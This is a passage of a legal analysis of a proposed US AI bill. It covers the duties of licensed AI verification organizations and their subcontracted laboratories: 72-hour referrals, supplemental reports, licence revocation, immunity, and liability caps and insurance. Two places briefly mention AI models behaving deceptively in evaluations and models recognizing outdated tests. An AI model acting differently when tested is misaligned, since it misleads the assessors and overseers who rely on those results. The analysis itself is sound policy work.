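An emergency order can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, but the order can last no more than 45 days. If the developer asks for a hearing within 10 days, the Secretary has 30 days to decide and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The laboratory's scientists may therefore have to explain their records at short notice.

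The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable and material risk, almost any that exists today could count as "present". On a narrower reading, a risk is imminent only if the harm itself could happen soon. If ordinary users can get working weapon instructions from a released model, the risk is imminent on either reading. If the laboratory got the same instructions from a version that has no safeguards and that nobody outside the developer can use, the risk would probably not be imminent on the narrower reading. The IVO and the laboratory should agree on examples like these before testing starts.

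The developer's own reporting duty may not cover the same problem. Section 4(h) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident that has already occurred, such as stolen model weights. A test result that reveals a dangerous ability usually isn't an incident, and the definition excludes deceptive behavior in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The IVO's referral may therefore be the only report the law requires anyone to make promptly.

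### Supplemental reports within seven days

Section 5(i) covers findings that go out of date. An IVO must send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days of determining any of the following:

- An earlier finding that the developer's mitigation was acceptable is no longer valid. For example, the laboratory discovers that faulty software blocked the model's tools during the tests.
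- The corrective actions that the IVO recommended would no longer be enough, perhaps because users have found a way around the filter it proposed.
- Something the developer said in its response to an earlier report is no longer accurate or is materially misleading. For example, the developer promised a new safeguard and then dropped the plan.

The determination must rest on new information, emerging model capabilities or material changes to a model. An old mistake the laboratory has just found should count as new information. The supplemental report must explain what changed, state whether the problem poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and recommend any further corrections. One discovery can therefore require both a referral within 72 hours and a supplemental report within seven days.

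A laboratory may find a fault in its method months after finishing its work for the IVO, while testing another company's model. Section 5(d)(2) applies to "the work the subcontractor performs", and the laboratory could argue that its duties ended with that work. The subcontract should require the laboratory to report such faults for as long as the IVO relies on its results. The laboratory can describe the fault without revealing anything about the other client.

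The public may not learn about the correction. Section 5(j) requires developers to publish redacted assessment reports but doesn't mention supplemental ones, so a reassuring report could stay on the developer's website after the IVO has withdrawn the report's main finding. The IVO should ask the developer to post a notice beside the old report, and a laboratory named in that report should be free to say that its finding no longer stands.

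### Whose determination starts the clock?

Suppose a biology laboratory concludes at 09:00 on Monday that the risk from a model is imminent. It tells the IVO at 09:00 on Thursday, and the IVO reaches its own determination at 17:00 on Friday.

| Time | Event | Hours after the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The laboratory concludes that the risk is imminent | 0 |
| Thursday, 09:00 | The laboratory tells the IVO; the referral is due if the laboratory's determination counts | 72 |
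| Friday, 17:00 | The IVO reaches its own determination | 104 |
| Following Monday, 17:00 | The referral is due at the latest if only the IVO's determination counts | 176 |

If the laboratory's determination counts, the deadline falls when the laboratory calls the IVO. If only the IVO's determination counts, the government might not hear about the danger for more than a week.

The wording favors the IVO. Section 5(p)(1)(B) applies when "an IVO determines" something and gives it 72 hours after "its determination", and an unlicensed laboratory isn't an IVO. The drafters could also have started the IVO's deadline earlier, using the test they wrote for developers in section 4(h). A developer's 72 hours begin when it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

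The content of the determination points the same way, since weighing a model's benefits against its risks is the IVO's job, not the laboratory's.

The argument for using the laboratory's determination relies on the pass-through in section 5(d)(2), because making a referral is one of the IVO's obligations under section 5. If the laboratory "stands in the place of" the IVO, the laboratory's conclusion should start the 72 hours. Otherwise, an IVO could gain several days by subcontracting the tests. The difficulty of weighing benefits also matters less in an extreme case, because a laboratory that sees a released model produce a complete weapon design needs little economic expertise to make the determination.

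Even if the biologist worked for the IVO, the clock wouldn't necessarily start until someone with authority to decide for the firm had done so. Subcontracting lengthens the delay mainly because the news has to pass between two organizations, so the extra days are a weaker objection to it than they seem.

Even if section 5(d)(2) applies, it seems to give the laboratory its own deadline without changing the IVO's. The laboratory would have to make the referral by Thursday at 09:00, and the IVO would still have 72 hours from Friday evening. It is unclear whether the IVO would also be in breach if the laboratory missed its deadline, because section 5(d)(1) keeps the IVO responsible for the regulatory obligations "of the IVO", which may not include the laboratory's separate duty.

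The IVO-only reading is stronger for the IVO's own deadline. However, it lets an IVO put off an awkward decision, since the 72 hours don't begin until it decides. The Under Secretary could address this in the licensing regulations by requiring an IVO to decide within a fixed time after a subcontractor's warning.

### When an agent's knowledge counts as its principal's

The general law of agency suggests a possible answer to the question. An agent agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. US courts ordinarily treat a principal as knowing what its agent knows if the information is material to the agent's duties, even if the agent never passed it on. Otherwise, a principal could avoid unwelcome facts by hiring people who kept quiet.

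The agent's knowledge generally doesn't count as the principal's if the agent was acting against the principal, solely for its own or someone else's purposes, or if it owed another person a duty to keep the information secret. The first exception might apply to a scientist who hid a result to please the developer, and the second to a laboratory that learned the fact in confidence from another client.

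A subcontractor isn't always an agent. A laboratory that uses its own methods and only delivers its results looks more like an independent contractor. If it follows the IVO's detailed instructions and requests documents from the developer in the IVO's name, it looks more like an agent, at least for those tasks. A contract clause saying that the laboratory is not an agent helps the IVO but isn't decisive, because courts look at how the two work together in practice.

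Even if a court finds that the laboratory was the IVO's agent, the IVO's deadline might not change. The rule attributes an agent's knowledge of facts to the principal, but section 5(p)(1)(B) depends on a decision. A court could hold that the IVO "knew" on Monday what the model had done and still find that it determined nothing until Friday. The result would be different if the IVO had authorized the laboratory to decide on its behalf, or under a test like the one in section 4(h), where knowing the facts is enough.

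### Contract terms that meet either deadline

An IVO can avoid the dispute by planning for the earlier deadline. The subcontract could set these rules:

1. The laboratory phones one of two named people at the IVO within four hours of suspecting an imminent risk, even if it hasn't finished its checks.
2. The people who can decide for the IVO meet within 24 hours of the call and record when they reached a decision and why.
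3. If they still haven't decided 48 hours after the laboratory's first suspicion, the IVO sends the Secretary the evidence it has and says which checks remain.

If the laboratory first suspected the risk on Monday at 09:00, the IVO would hear by 13:00 that day and the Secretary by Wednesday at 09:00, a day before the stricter deadline. The IVO must still act as soon as practicable, so it can't wait until Wednesday to report a confirmed finding.

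The drawback is that the Secretary will receive some false alarms. A referral doesn't oblige the Secretary to issue an order, but if the Secretary issued a provisional order based on half-finished tests and it lapsed, it might be hard to act again when the tests were complete. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order restricting the same activity unless the facts are materially different, and can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force. An early referral should therefore separate confirmed results from suspicions.

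The IVO should usually tell the developer too, since the developer can switch off a dangerous feature faster than the government can issue an order. The bill neither requires nor forbids this when the IVO makes a referral. An IVO that suspects the developer of hiding evidence could speak to the Secretary first.

### Staying available after the report

After the signing partner signs, the IVO may still need the laboratory's help to give an opinion on the developer's response.

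| Step | After an assessment report | After a supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| The developer describes its response to the IVO | Within 14 days of receiving the report | Within 7 days of receiving the report |
| The IVO gives its opinion | Within 7 days of receiving the description | Within 7 days of receiving the description |
| The developer files its response and the opinion with the Under Secretary | Within 30 days of receiving the report | Within 21 days of receiving the report |

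If the developer receives an assessment report on 31 August, the developer's description is due by 14 September and the IVO's opinion by 21 September. The developer then has until 30 September to file. If it sends the description on 5 September instead, the IVO's opinion is due by 12 September. The IVO should therefore reserve the laboratory's time for the whole three weeks and pay for it even if the developer needs no help from biologists. Supplemental reports come without warning, so the subcontract should also name a second scientist who can step in.

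Seven days is too short to repeat a biology study. If the developer has already built a new filter, the laboratory can try the attacks that worked before and some variations on them. If the developer only intends to build one, the laboratory can comment on the design. The opinion should distinguish tested measures from promises that nobody could test. The laboratory should also have time booked for a later check, because the IVO may have to issue a supplemental report if the developer's account of its plans becomes inaccurate.

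### Repeat assessments ordered by the government

Under section 5(h), the Under Secretary can order another assessment at any time. The order can require the developer to obtain one, or require "a licensed IVO" to submit a report. Its purpose may be to reproduce or validate findings, check corrective actions, or monitor a significant change in risk, for instance after a critical safety incident. The bill sets no deadline for the work and doesn't say who pays, so the original subcontract should include a daily rate for it.

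The best choice of laboratory depends on the purpose of the order. The original laboratory is a good choice for checking a corrective action, since it can run the same tests before and after the change. But it would probably repeat any mistake in its method, so it is poorly suited to validating its own findings. The phrase "a licensed IVO" allows the Under Secretary to choose a different IVO for validation, and that IVO should avoid hiring the same laboratory. With so few specialists available, it may have to settle for a different team at that laboratory and a redesigned test.

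Whoever does the work will need the original test plan, software and transcripts, which the IVO must keep for five years. The model is harder to preserve because developers often replace old versions, and the bill doesn't expressly require them to keep those versions. An IVO could argue that the tested version is among the "materials supporting the report" that a developer must retain, but it would be safer to get the developer's written promise to keep that version available for repeat tests.

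### If the subcontractor has closed, lost staff or joined the developer

If the laboratory closes, it can't answer the IVO's questions, and a claim for breach of contract won't produce an opinion in seven days. The IVO's copy of the records helps only if someone else can use it. The subcontract should require the laboratory to deliver working test software and scoring instructions with its results, and to let the IVO and any replacement laboratory use them. If the laboratory considers its test questions too valuable to hand over, a neutral company could hold them and release them when the laboratory closes. The subcontract should also keep the developer's secrets out of any sale of the laboratory's computers.

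Sometimes the laboratory stays open, but the scientists who ran the tests leave. The IVO could then hire one of them directly for the follow-up, unless the subcontract forbids it from recruiting the laboratory's former staff.

It is more troublesome if a scientist goes to work for the developer. That scientist shouldn't help the IVO judge the developer's response, though the IVO can still ask them what an unclear note in the records means. The same applies to the whole laboratory if the developer buys it. The bill requires the signing partner to certify in the assessment report that there are no conflicts of interest, but it doesn't require this in the later opinion. An IVO should apply the same standard to both, since a developer could gain as much from a lenient opinion as from a lenient report.

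The move doesn't automatically invalidate the earlier findings. The IVO should find out when the job or sale talks began and have another specialist recheck the results from that period, starting with those that favored the developer. The talks give less reason to recheck critical findings, because someone hoping for a job would have had little incentive to exaggerate the danger. If the recheck shows that a reassuring finding was wrong, the IVO must issue a supplemental report within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

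If neither the IVO's own biologist nor a replacement can judge a proposed safeguard in the seven days the IVO has to give its opinion, the IVO should say that it lacked an expert and so couldn't determine whether the safeguard is adequate. It can then arrange the missing tests and report the result before the next six-month deadline, because section 5(f) lets an IVO report more often.

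## Who bears the consequences when subcontracted work is wrong

Suppose the cyber subcontractor in the invented $6 million assessment wrongly reports that a model can't break into a power company's control systems. The Under Secretary may take away the IVO's licence, and the government may seek fines. People injured in an attack may sue, and the developer, the IVO and the subcontractor may claim against one another. The July U.S. House bill protects the IVO from most of these lawsuits but not from losing its licence, and leaves the subcontractor's position unclear.

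### Losing the licence

Section 3(c)(2)(C) requires the Under Secretary to revoke a licence on any of six findings. Subcontracted work could lead to each of them:

| Finding about the IVO | How a subcontractor could cause it |
|---|---|
| Its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | The plan names a laboratory that no longer does the work |
| It departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work | A weaker laboratory has replaced the one in the plan |
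| A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry | A developer buys the laboratory, and the IVO keeps using it |
| Models it verified don't achieve acceptable mitigation | The laboratory missed a dangerous ability |
| Its methods have become obsolete | The laboratory still uses tests that new models recognize |
| It has failed to comply with section 5 | The laboratory destroyed its test records |

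The finding about failed models is the most dangerous for an IVO that subcontracts, because it doesn't depend on fault. To keep its licence, the IVO must show that it identified the problem in a report, that it recommended adequate corrections, and that the model's failure was due to the developer's failure to make those corrections "and not to any deficiency in the IVO's assessment". An IVO can't show any of this if its subcontractor missed the problem. The Under Secretary would then have to revoke the licence, even if the IVO had watched the test sessions, repeated 60 runs and hired a second expert.

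An IVO could lose its licence even if nobody has been hurt. Mitigation is unacceptable whenever a model's catastrophic risk outweighs its benefits, so a better test by another IVO could be enough, if it revealed such a risk.

The rule may also discourage an IVO from correcting mistakes. If the laboratory finds a fault in its own software, the IVO has to file a supplemental report, which counts as identifying the problem. But the report would also show that the model had been inadequately protected because of the assessment, not because the developer ignored advice, and so would be evidence for revoking the IVO's licence. The regulations could reduce this disincentive by no longer treating a finding as a deficiency once it has been promptly corrected, though that would stretch the bill's wording.

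The finding on compliance with section 5 is strict in a different way, since the failure doesn't have to be material. Read literally, it means an IVO would lose its licence if its laboratory threw away one day's notes. The federal Administrative Procedure Act would usually protect the IVO, because an agency must give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before revoking the licence, unless the holder acted willfully or public health, interest or safety requires faster action. An IVO can use that chance to recover lost notes from a backup, but it can't go back and find a danger that its laboratory missed.

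The Under Secretary might not use a penalty as severe as revoking a licence. If four IVOs rely on the same biology laboratory and its method is faulty, the Under Secretary might have to revoke all four licences, and the developers would have nobody left to assess them. Financial regulators faced a similar problem after Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, was convicted of obstructing justice and stopped auditing public companies in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but only four large firms were left, so regulators had a strong reason not to put another out of business. Suspending an IVO from one type of work, such as biology, would be a more credible threat. The Under Secretary may be able to create a power to do this, because section 3(c)(4) lets the regulations specify when an IVO must take corrective action instead of losing its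 licence.

A subcontracted laboratory has no licence to lose, but the Under Secretary can reject plans that name one with a bad record. For a laboratory that depends on this work, such rejections could be as serious as losing a licence, but the bill gives the laboratory no hearing because it isn't the applicant.

### Fines and crimes

The bill sets no fine for violating section 5(o)'s ban on knowing misrepresentations and omissions, because the civil penalties in sections 4 and 5 apply only to developers. An IVO that lies in a report would instead lose its licence for failing to comply with section 5.

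The Attorney General might be able to get a court order against the IVO, because section 5(p)(2)(B) permits a lawsuit for "an injunction ensuring compliance with the provisions of this section", and section 5 includes the IVO's duties. But the provision is under the heading "Developer violations", so a court would probably limit it to developers.

The only penalty in the bill that clearly can apply to an auditor or a subcontractor is in section 8, on emergency orders. An order binds the developer and anyone else who has actual notice of it and "acts in concert or participation" with the developer in the activity it restricts. The penalty is up to $10 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Under the bill, a person who willfully violates an order, or willfully gets someone else to violate one, can also face up to 10 years in prison.

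Suppose the Secretary suspends all internal use of a model, and the developer asks the laboratory to test a new safeguard on it. Unless the suspension order allows testing, the laboratory could violate it by running the test. An order may define its restrictions by purpose, so the IVO should ask the Secretary for a written exception for testing before anyone starts the model.

A general federal law on false statements fills part of the gap left by section 5(o). Under that law, it is a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, which would include an IVO's report to the Under Secretary. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A laboratory director who invents results for that report could also be guilty, because federal law punishes anyone who willfully causes another person to commit the prohibited act. Carelessness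 isn't enough for either offense.

### What the immunity in section 5(q) covers

Section 5(q) protects an IVO from all claims under federal or state law for loss related to "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" from a model it assessed. The IVO must have been licensed at the time of the assessment, but it keeps the protection if it later loses its licence.

The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by willful misconduct. The claimant has to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, which asks only whether something is more likely than not. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act, a 2005 law that protects companies supplying vaccines and other products in a health emergency. Under that definition, the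 person must have:

- acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose
- known that there was no legal or factual justification
- disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit

Even a reckless IVO would be immune under this test. The claimant also can't demand the IVO's documents until the IVO has had a reasonable opportunity to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court has ruled on any such request. Without a whistleblower or an official investigation, the claimant probably couldn't find evidence of a false report in time.

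Victims who lose only property get nothing from the IVO, however badly it behaved. For example, if a model causes $3 billion of damage to a power grid and nobody is hurt, the exception doesn't apply.

The immunity may not cover smaller disasters. An attack that kills 40 people and does little damage falls below the bill's thresholds for a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people or $1 billion). The victims' families could argue that no catastrophic risk materialized and sue the IVO for ordinary negligence, which they could not do if 60 people had died. The IVO would reply that the same risk materialized in both cases and only the number of people in the building differed. The bill's wording allows either argument, so liability is hard to predict in such cases, although the provision was meant to make it predictable.

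Victims can still sue the developer, because Section 5(q) doesn't protect it, and a company large enough to need an IVO has had more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. But the developer can't pass any of the cost to the IVO, because the IVO's immunity covers "all claims for loss", including claims for breach of contract.

### Does an unlicensed subcontractor share the immunity?

A subcontractor could argue that it shares the IVO's immunity, because section 5(d)(2) makes it "stand in the place of the retaining IVO". If the subcontractor has to meet the IVO's duties, it seems unfair to deny it the protection that comes with them. Denying it would also undermine the purpose of the immunity, because injured people who can't sue the IVO would sue the subcontractor, and subcontractors that foresaw this would refuse the work or charge much more. The IVO would then lack the specialists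 that section 5(d) was written to provide.

The argument against immunity for a subcontracted laboratory starts with section 5(q), which protects "an IVO" that "was licensed by the Under Secretary". A laboratory without a licence meets neither condition. On the narrow reading of section 5(d)(2), the laboratory takes on only the IVO's duties, not its immunity. Courts also tend to read immunities narrowly because they take away people's right to sue.

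The PREP Act further strengthens the case against reading section 5(q) to protect subcontractors. The Act's definition of a protected manufacturer expressly includes contractors and subcontractors. Section 5(q) takes its definition of willful misconduct from the Act but leaves out the protection for subcontractors, and a court would probably treat that omission as deliberate.

A laboratory should therefore assume that it has no immunity. It could get some by applying for its own IVO licence, since section 5(q) doesn't limit the protection to the IVO that signs the report. But a licence would be expensive for a laboratory that only wants to test pathogens, and the laboratory would still have to argue that it "assessed" the model when it tested only one risk.

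### If the subcontractor lies

Suppose the laboratory's director takes a bribe from the developer and reports 30 successful runs as failures. The IVO suspects nothing and gives the model a good report, and a terrorist group then uses the model in an attack that kills 80 people. The families can sue the IVO only if the director's lie counts as "willful misconduct by the IVO".

One could argue that a subcontractor's deliberate wrongdoing should count as the IVO's, because the IVO remains "fully responsible for the assessment" under section 5(d)(1). Courts often treat an employee's deliberate wrongdoing as the employer's if it was part of the job, since a company can act only through people. The same reasoning would apply when the IVO sends the job to a laboratory that acts in its place.

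The IVO would reply that being responsible for an assessment doesn't establish intent. The definition requires a wrongful purpose and actual knowledge, and the IVO had neither. Section 5(q)(2)(B) also protects an IVO that "acted consistent with its obligations" and the applicable rules. The families could dispute that the IVO did so, because the signing partner certified an inaccurate report. Even if they won that point, they would have to prove the IVO's own intent.

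The IVO has the better argument unless one of its staff knew about the lie or the laboratory was acting as its agent. Even if the laboratory was its agent, the director's bribe-taking might not be attributed to the IVO, since the director was working against it. The families would have a much stronger claim if the IVO's own biologist had falsified the results to please the firm's client. An IVO therefore has a bad incentive to subcontract the riskiest tests, because doing so reduces its liability for deliberate fraud.

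The position of the laboratory depends on how a court reads "stand in the place of":

| | Careless laboratory | Laboratory that falsifies results |
|---|---|---|
| It has no immunity | Victims can sue it under state law | Victims can sue it under state law |
| It shares the IVO's immunity | Victims can't sue it | Victims can sue it only for death or serious injury, with the higher standard of proof |

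### The case for and against immunity

Benjamin Cardozo, then chief judge of New York's highest court, gave the classic argument for protecting auditors in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). A lender had relied on an audit that missed fraud in a rubber importer's accounts. Cardozo refused to let the lender sue for negligence, because auditors would otherwise face "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The lender could still sue for fraud, so the rule broadly resembles section 5(q). However, it protected auditors from claims over lost money, not deaths.

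The argument is stronger for AI assessments because the possible losses are much larger than the fees. At $6 million for six months, an IVO would need more than 80 years of fees from one client to cover $1 billion of damage, even if it spent nothing on staff. A careful firm might refuse the work, leaving it to firms with too little money to be worth suing. King supports the July bill because it relies on licensed IVOs and doesn't fix technical standards in law. That design works only if good firms apply. Fathom wants many verifiers to compete. It takes no corporate donations, so its support for the bill is unlikely to reflect an audit firm's wish for protection.

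The New Jersey Supreme Court took the opposite view of auditors' liability in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983). It let investors who had relied on faulty accounts sue the auditor for negligence, partly because it expected wider liability to make auditors more careful and thought they could spread the cost through insurance and fees. The state's legislature narrowed that rule in 1995. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that AI developers should pay for the risks they impose on others, with compulsory insurance and extra damages after near misses. His proposal is about developers, but the same reasoning counts against shielding auditors from liability, because a firm that never pays for missing a danger has less reason to look for one.

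The threat of losing its licence partly answers this objection. An IVO that misses a serious danger could lose its whole business, so it has a strong reason to be careful even if nobody can sue. But this does not compensate victims, who must rely on the developer. The developer may deny fault, or may be unable to pay after a large enough disaster. The SAFE AI Act discussion draft would make victims' claims easier because, according to Hashim and colleagues, it would hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. But a terrorist's deliberate misuse of a model might not count as an unintended action by the model.

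US nuclear law shows that Congress can protect suppliers without leaving victims uncompensated. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool after an accident. Together, the insurance and the pool provide more than $10 billion and cover anyone who might be liable, including suppliers and subcontractors. A similar scheme for AI would have to charge about five developers instead of the owners of more than 90 reactors, but the developers are much richer than any laboratory.

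Some limit on an IVO's liability is justified, because no auditor could pay for a catastrophe. But the July bill protects even a reckless IVO completely, and it probably gives a careful biology laboratory no protection. Leaving a laboratory with $5 million in annual revenue liable for a catastrophe would discourage specialists while adding almost nothing to what victims receive. A better rule would cover subcontractors, exclude any firm that was reckless, and require the developer to carry insurance for the victims.

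### The ordinary rules on hired help

Where section 5(q) doesn't apply, ordinary contract and tort law determines who pays. Section 5(q) doesn't cover leaks of secrets, false alarms that delay a product, or, probably, accidents too small to be catastrophic. It also doesn't cover any work by auditors under the White House accord or for Illinois compliance audits, because those auditors aren't IVOs under the federal bill.

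In contract law, a company can usually hire someone else to do work it has promised, but it remains liable if the work is bad. An IVO that promised the developer a careful security test has broken that promise if the subcontractor's test was careless, even if the IVO chose the subcontractor well. Only the developer can release the IVO from the promise. Article 33 of the EU AI Act similarly makes a notified body fully responsible for the tasks it subcontracts.

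Under tort law, by contrast, which covers injuries to people who have no contract with the wrongdoer, a company that hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's negligence. Courts make exceptions if the company chose an incompetent contractor or kept control over how the work was done. An IVO that approves test plans and sends detailed instructions has more control than one that waits for the results, so good supervision may increase its liability for the subcontractor's mistakes. The IVO should supervise anyway, since it could lose its licence if a danger goes unnoticed.

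Another exception is the non-delegable duty, which leaves a person liable even if they hire someone competent to carry it out. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), the California Supreme Court held a driver liable for a crash caused by a garage's bad brake repair. She had no reason to suspect the repair, but the law required her to keep her brakes in working order, and she couldn't pass that duty to the garage. Courts often treat safety duties in statutes this way.

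Section 5(d) seems to create a non-delegable duty, because the IVO remains "fully responsible" for the assessment. A driver owes a duty of this kind to other people on the road, but the bill doesn't specify to whom the IVO is responsible. A court could decide that the IVO is responsible only to the Under Secretary.

An injured stranger would also have to show that the auditor owed them a duty of care. US courts have sometimes accepted that safety testers can owe this duty. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware let a worker injured by an exploding fire extinguisher pursue a claim against Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design. A stranger who lost only money would have a much harder case, since courts usually don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses.

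### The PIP breast implants

The litigation over Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer, shows what can happen to a certifier with no immunity. PIP hired a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland LGA Products, to check its quality system under the EU's 1993 medical devices directive. An affiliate, TÜV Rheinland France, carried out audits at the factory.

In March 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. PIP had hidden the industrial silicone from the auditors. The company collapsed that year, and in 2013 a Marseille court convicted its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud. Hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. Since PIP had no money to compensate them, many sought compensation from the certifier.

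Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received her implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued the German notified body for €40,000, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required of a notified body.

The EU court ruled in case C-219/15, on 16 February 2017, that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfill its obligations. The court also held that the purpose of a notified body's work is to protect patients, but left the conditions under which patients can claim damages to national law.

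The German court then rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, because there was no finding that the notified body had ignored a warning sign. But in February 2020, the same court revived a separate claim by a health insurer. It held that the rules on notified bodies exist partly to protect patients and can therefore support a claim for damages.

The French courts changed direction several times:

| Date | Court | Decision |
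|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | The German notified body and its French affiliate both failed in their duties; more than 1,600 women each get a provisional €3,000 |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence Court of Appeal | Reversed: neither company was at fault |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court, in a separate case | About €60 million in provisional payments to some 20,000 women |
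| October 2018 | Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court | Overturned the 2015 ruling and sent the case to Paris |
| May 2021 | Paris Court of Appeal | TÜV Rheinland was negligent, in a case involving about 2,700 women |

Litigation over individual women's compensation continued after the Paris ruling.

Under the EU court's test, the outcome depends heavily on what the auditors knew or should have noticed. A subcontractor may see a warning sign that the lead firm doesn't. If a laboratory notices that a developer has swapped the model halfway through the tests but doesn't report it, the IVO can't investigate. The subcontract should require the laboratory to report anything that suggests the developer is deceiving the assessors, even if it is unrelated to the laboratory's own tests.

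The 2013 ruling against both companies also shows that a firm can face claims over a certificate that another firm issued. It is weaker evidence that an independent laboratory could face such claims, because the two TÜV companies belonged to one group and shared a name.

PIP gives mixed evidence on immunity. Europe's notified bodies have certified devices without it for decades, and TÜV Rheinland is still in business, so the threat of lawsuits doesn't drive every auditor away. But the provisional payment of €60 million is small compared with the damage that would count as catastrophic. Some notified bodies left the device market after the scandal, but EU governments had tightened the rules on who could certify devices, so it's hard to tell how much the fear of lawsuits contributed. A right to sue also doesn't guarantee quick compensation, since the women's case, which began in Toulon, didn't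 reach the Paris ruling until 2021.

### An invented $20 million loss

Suppose the cyber subcontractor in the $6 million assessment creates an account to test the developer's storage systems and forgets to delete it. A thief uses the account to copy source code and product plans, and the developer loses $20 million. Nobody is hurt and the model weights are safe, so the immunity doesn't apply.

The developer claims the full $20 million from the IVO, which had promised to keep its systems secure and set no limit on its own liability. The IVO then claims against the subcontractor, but their contract caps the subcontractor's liability at twice its $1.2 million fee. The IVO recovers $2.4 million and bears the other $17.6 million before its own insurance, which is about four and a half times the $3.9 million it kept from the assessment.

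Different terms would divide the loss differently:

| Terms | Subcontractor pays ($ million) | IVO bears ($ million) | Developer bears ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcontractor capped at twice its fee | 2.4 | 17.6 | 0 |
| Subcontractor has a separate $10 million cap for security breaches | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Subcontractor has no cap, but only $6 million in insurance and assets | 6.0 | 14.0 | 0 |
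| Subcontractor capped at twice its fee, and IVO capped at twice the $6 million total | 2.4 | 9.6 | 8.0 |

Removing the subcontractor's liability cap gives the IVO limited protection, because a small firm can't pay $20 million even if it agreed to. A separate, higher cap for security breaches is more useful if the subcontractor must also carry insurance for that amount. The IVO should negotiate its contracts with the developer and the subcontractor at the same time. Otherwise, it may accept unlimited liability to the developer and then find that no good subcontractor will share it.

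Courts generally won't enforce a liability cap that protects a company from its own deliberate wrongdoing, and New York courts also won't enforce one that covers gross negligence. A cap doesn't bind injured people who never signed the contract. It may not bind the developer either, if the subcontract lets the developer enforce the security terms directly, so the cap should expressly cover those claims.

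### Indemnities and insurance

The IVO will usually want an indemnity from the subcontractor, meaning a promise to cover the IVO's losses from claims caused by the subcontractor's mistakes. A capped indemnity adds little money, but it can oblige the subcontractor to pay the IVO's legal costs from the start.

The laboratory needs the IVO's indemnity more for catastrophes, because under the July bill victims could probably sue the laboratory but not the IVO. However, the IVO is immune from "all claims for loss" related to a catastrophe, and these might include the laboratory's claim under the indemnity, which could make the indemnity worthless. A contract clause waiving the IVO's immunity against the laboratory might solve this, since people can often waive legal protections that exist for their own benefit, but no court has considered such a waiver for section 5(q). An insurance policy that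 covers the laboratory directly would be safer, because the insurer has no immunity.

The July bill doesn't require an IVO or a subcontractor to carry insurance. The Under Secretary could add the requirement to the licensing regulations, and until then the contracts have to provide for it. Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in expert work, but a policy may have several gaps that matter here:

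- It may exclude bodily injury, which is the main loss in a biological attack.
- It may exclude liability that the laboratory accepted only by contract, such as a broad indemnity.
- It usually covers claims made while the policy is in force, so a laboratory that cancels it after the assessment has no cover for a claim the following year.
- It may exclude losses connected with AI. Some insurers have begun to add such exclusions to business policies.

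The IVO should therefore read the subcontractor's insurance policy rather than just accept a certificate that one exists. It should also require the cover to last at least the five years that the laboratory must keep its records.

The IVO's own insurance would reduce its loss in the $20 million example, but the amount depends on who keeps the subcontractor's $2.4 million payment. With a $10 million policy and no deductible, the IVO bears $7.6 million if it keeps the payment and $10 million if the policy gives the payment to the insurer. Many US states let the policyholder recover its whole loss before the insurer takes a share, but a policy can often change that order. The insurer may also refuse to pay if the IVO gave up its right to claim against the subcontractor without the insurer's consent, so the IVO should get consent to the cap before it signs the subcontract.
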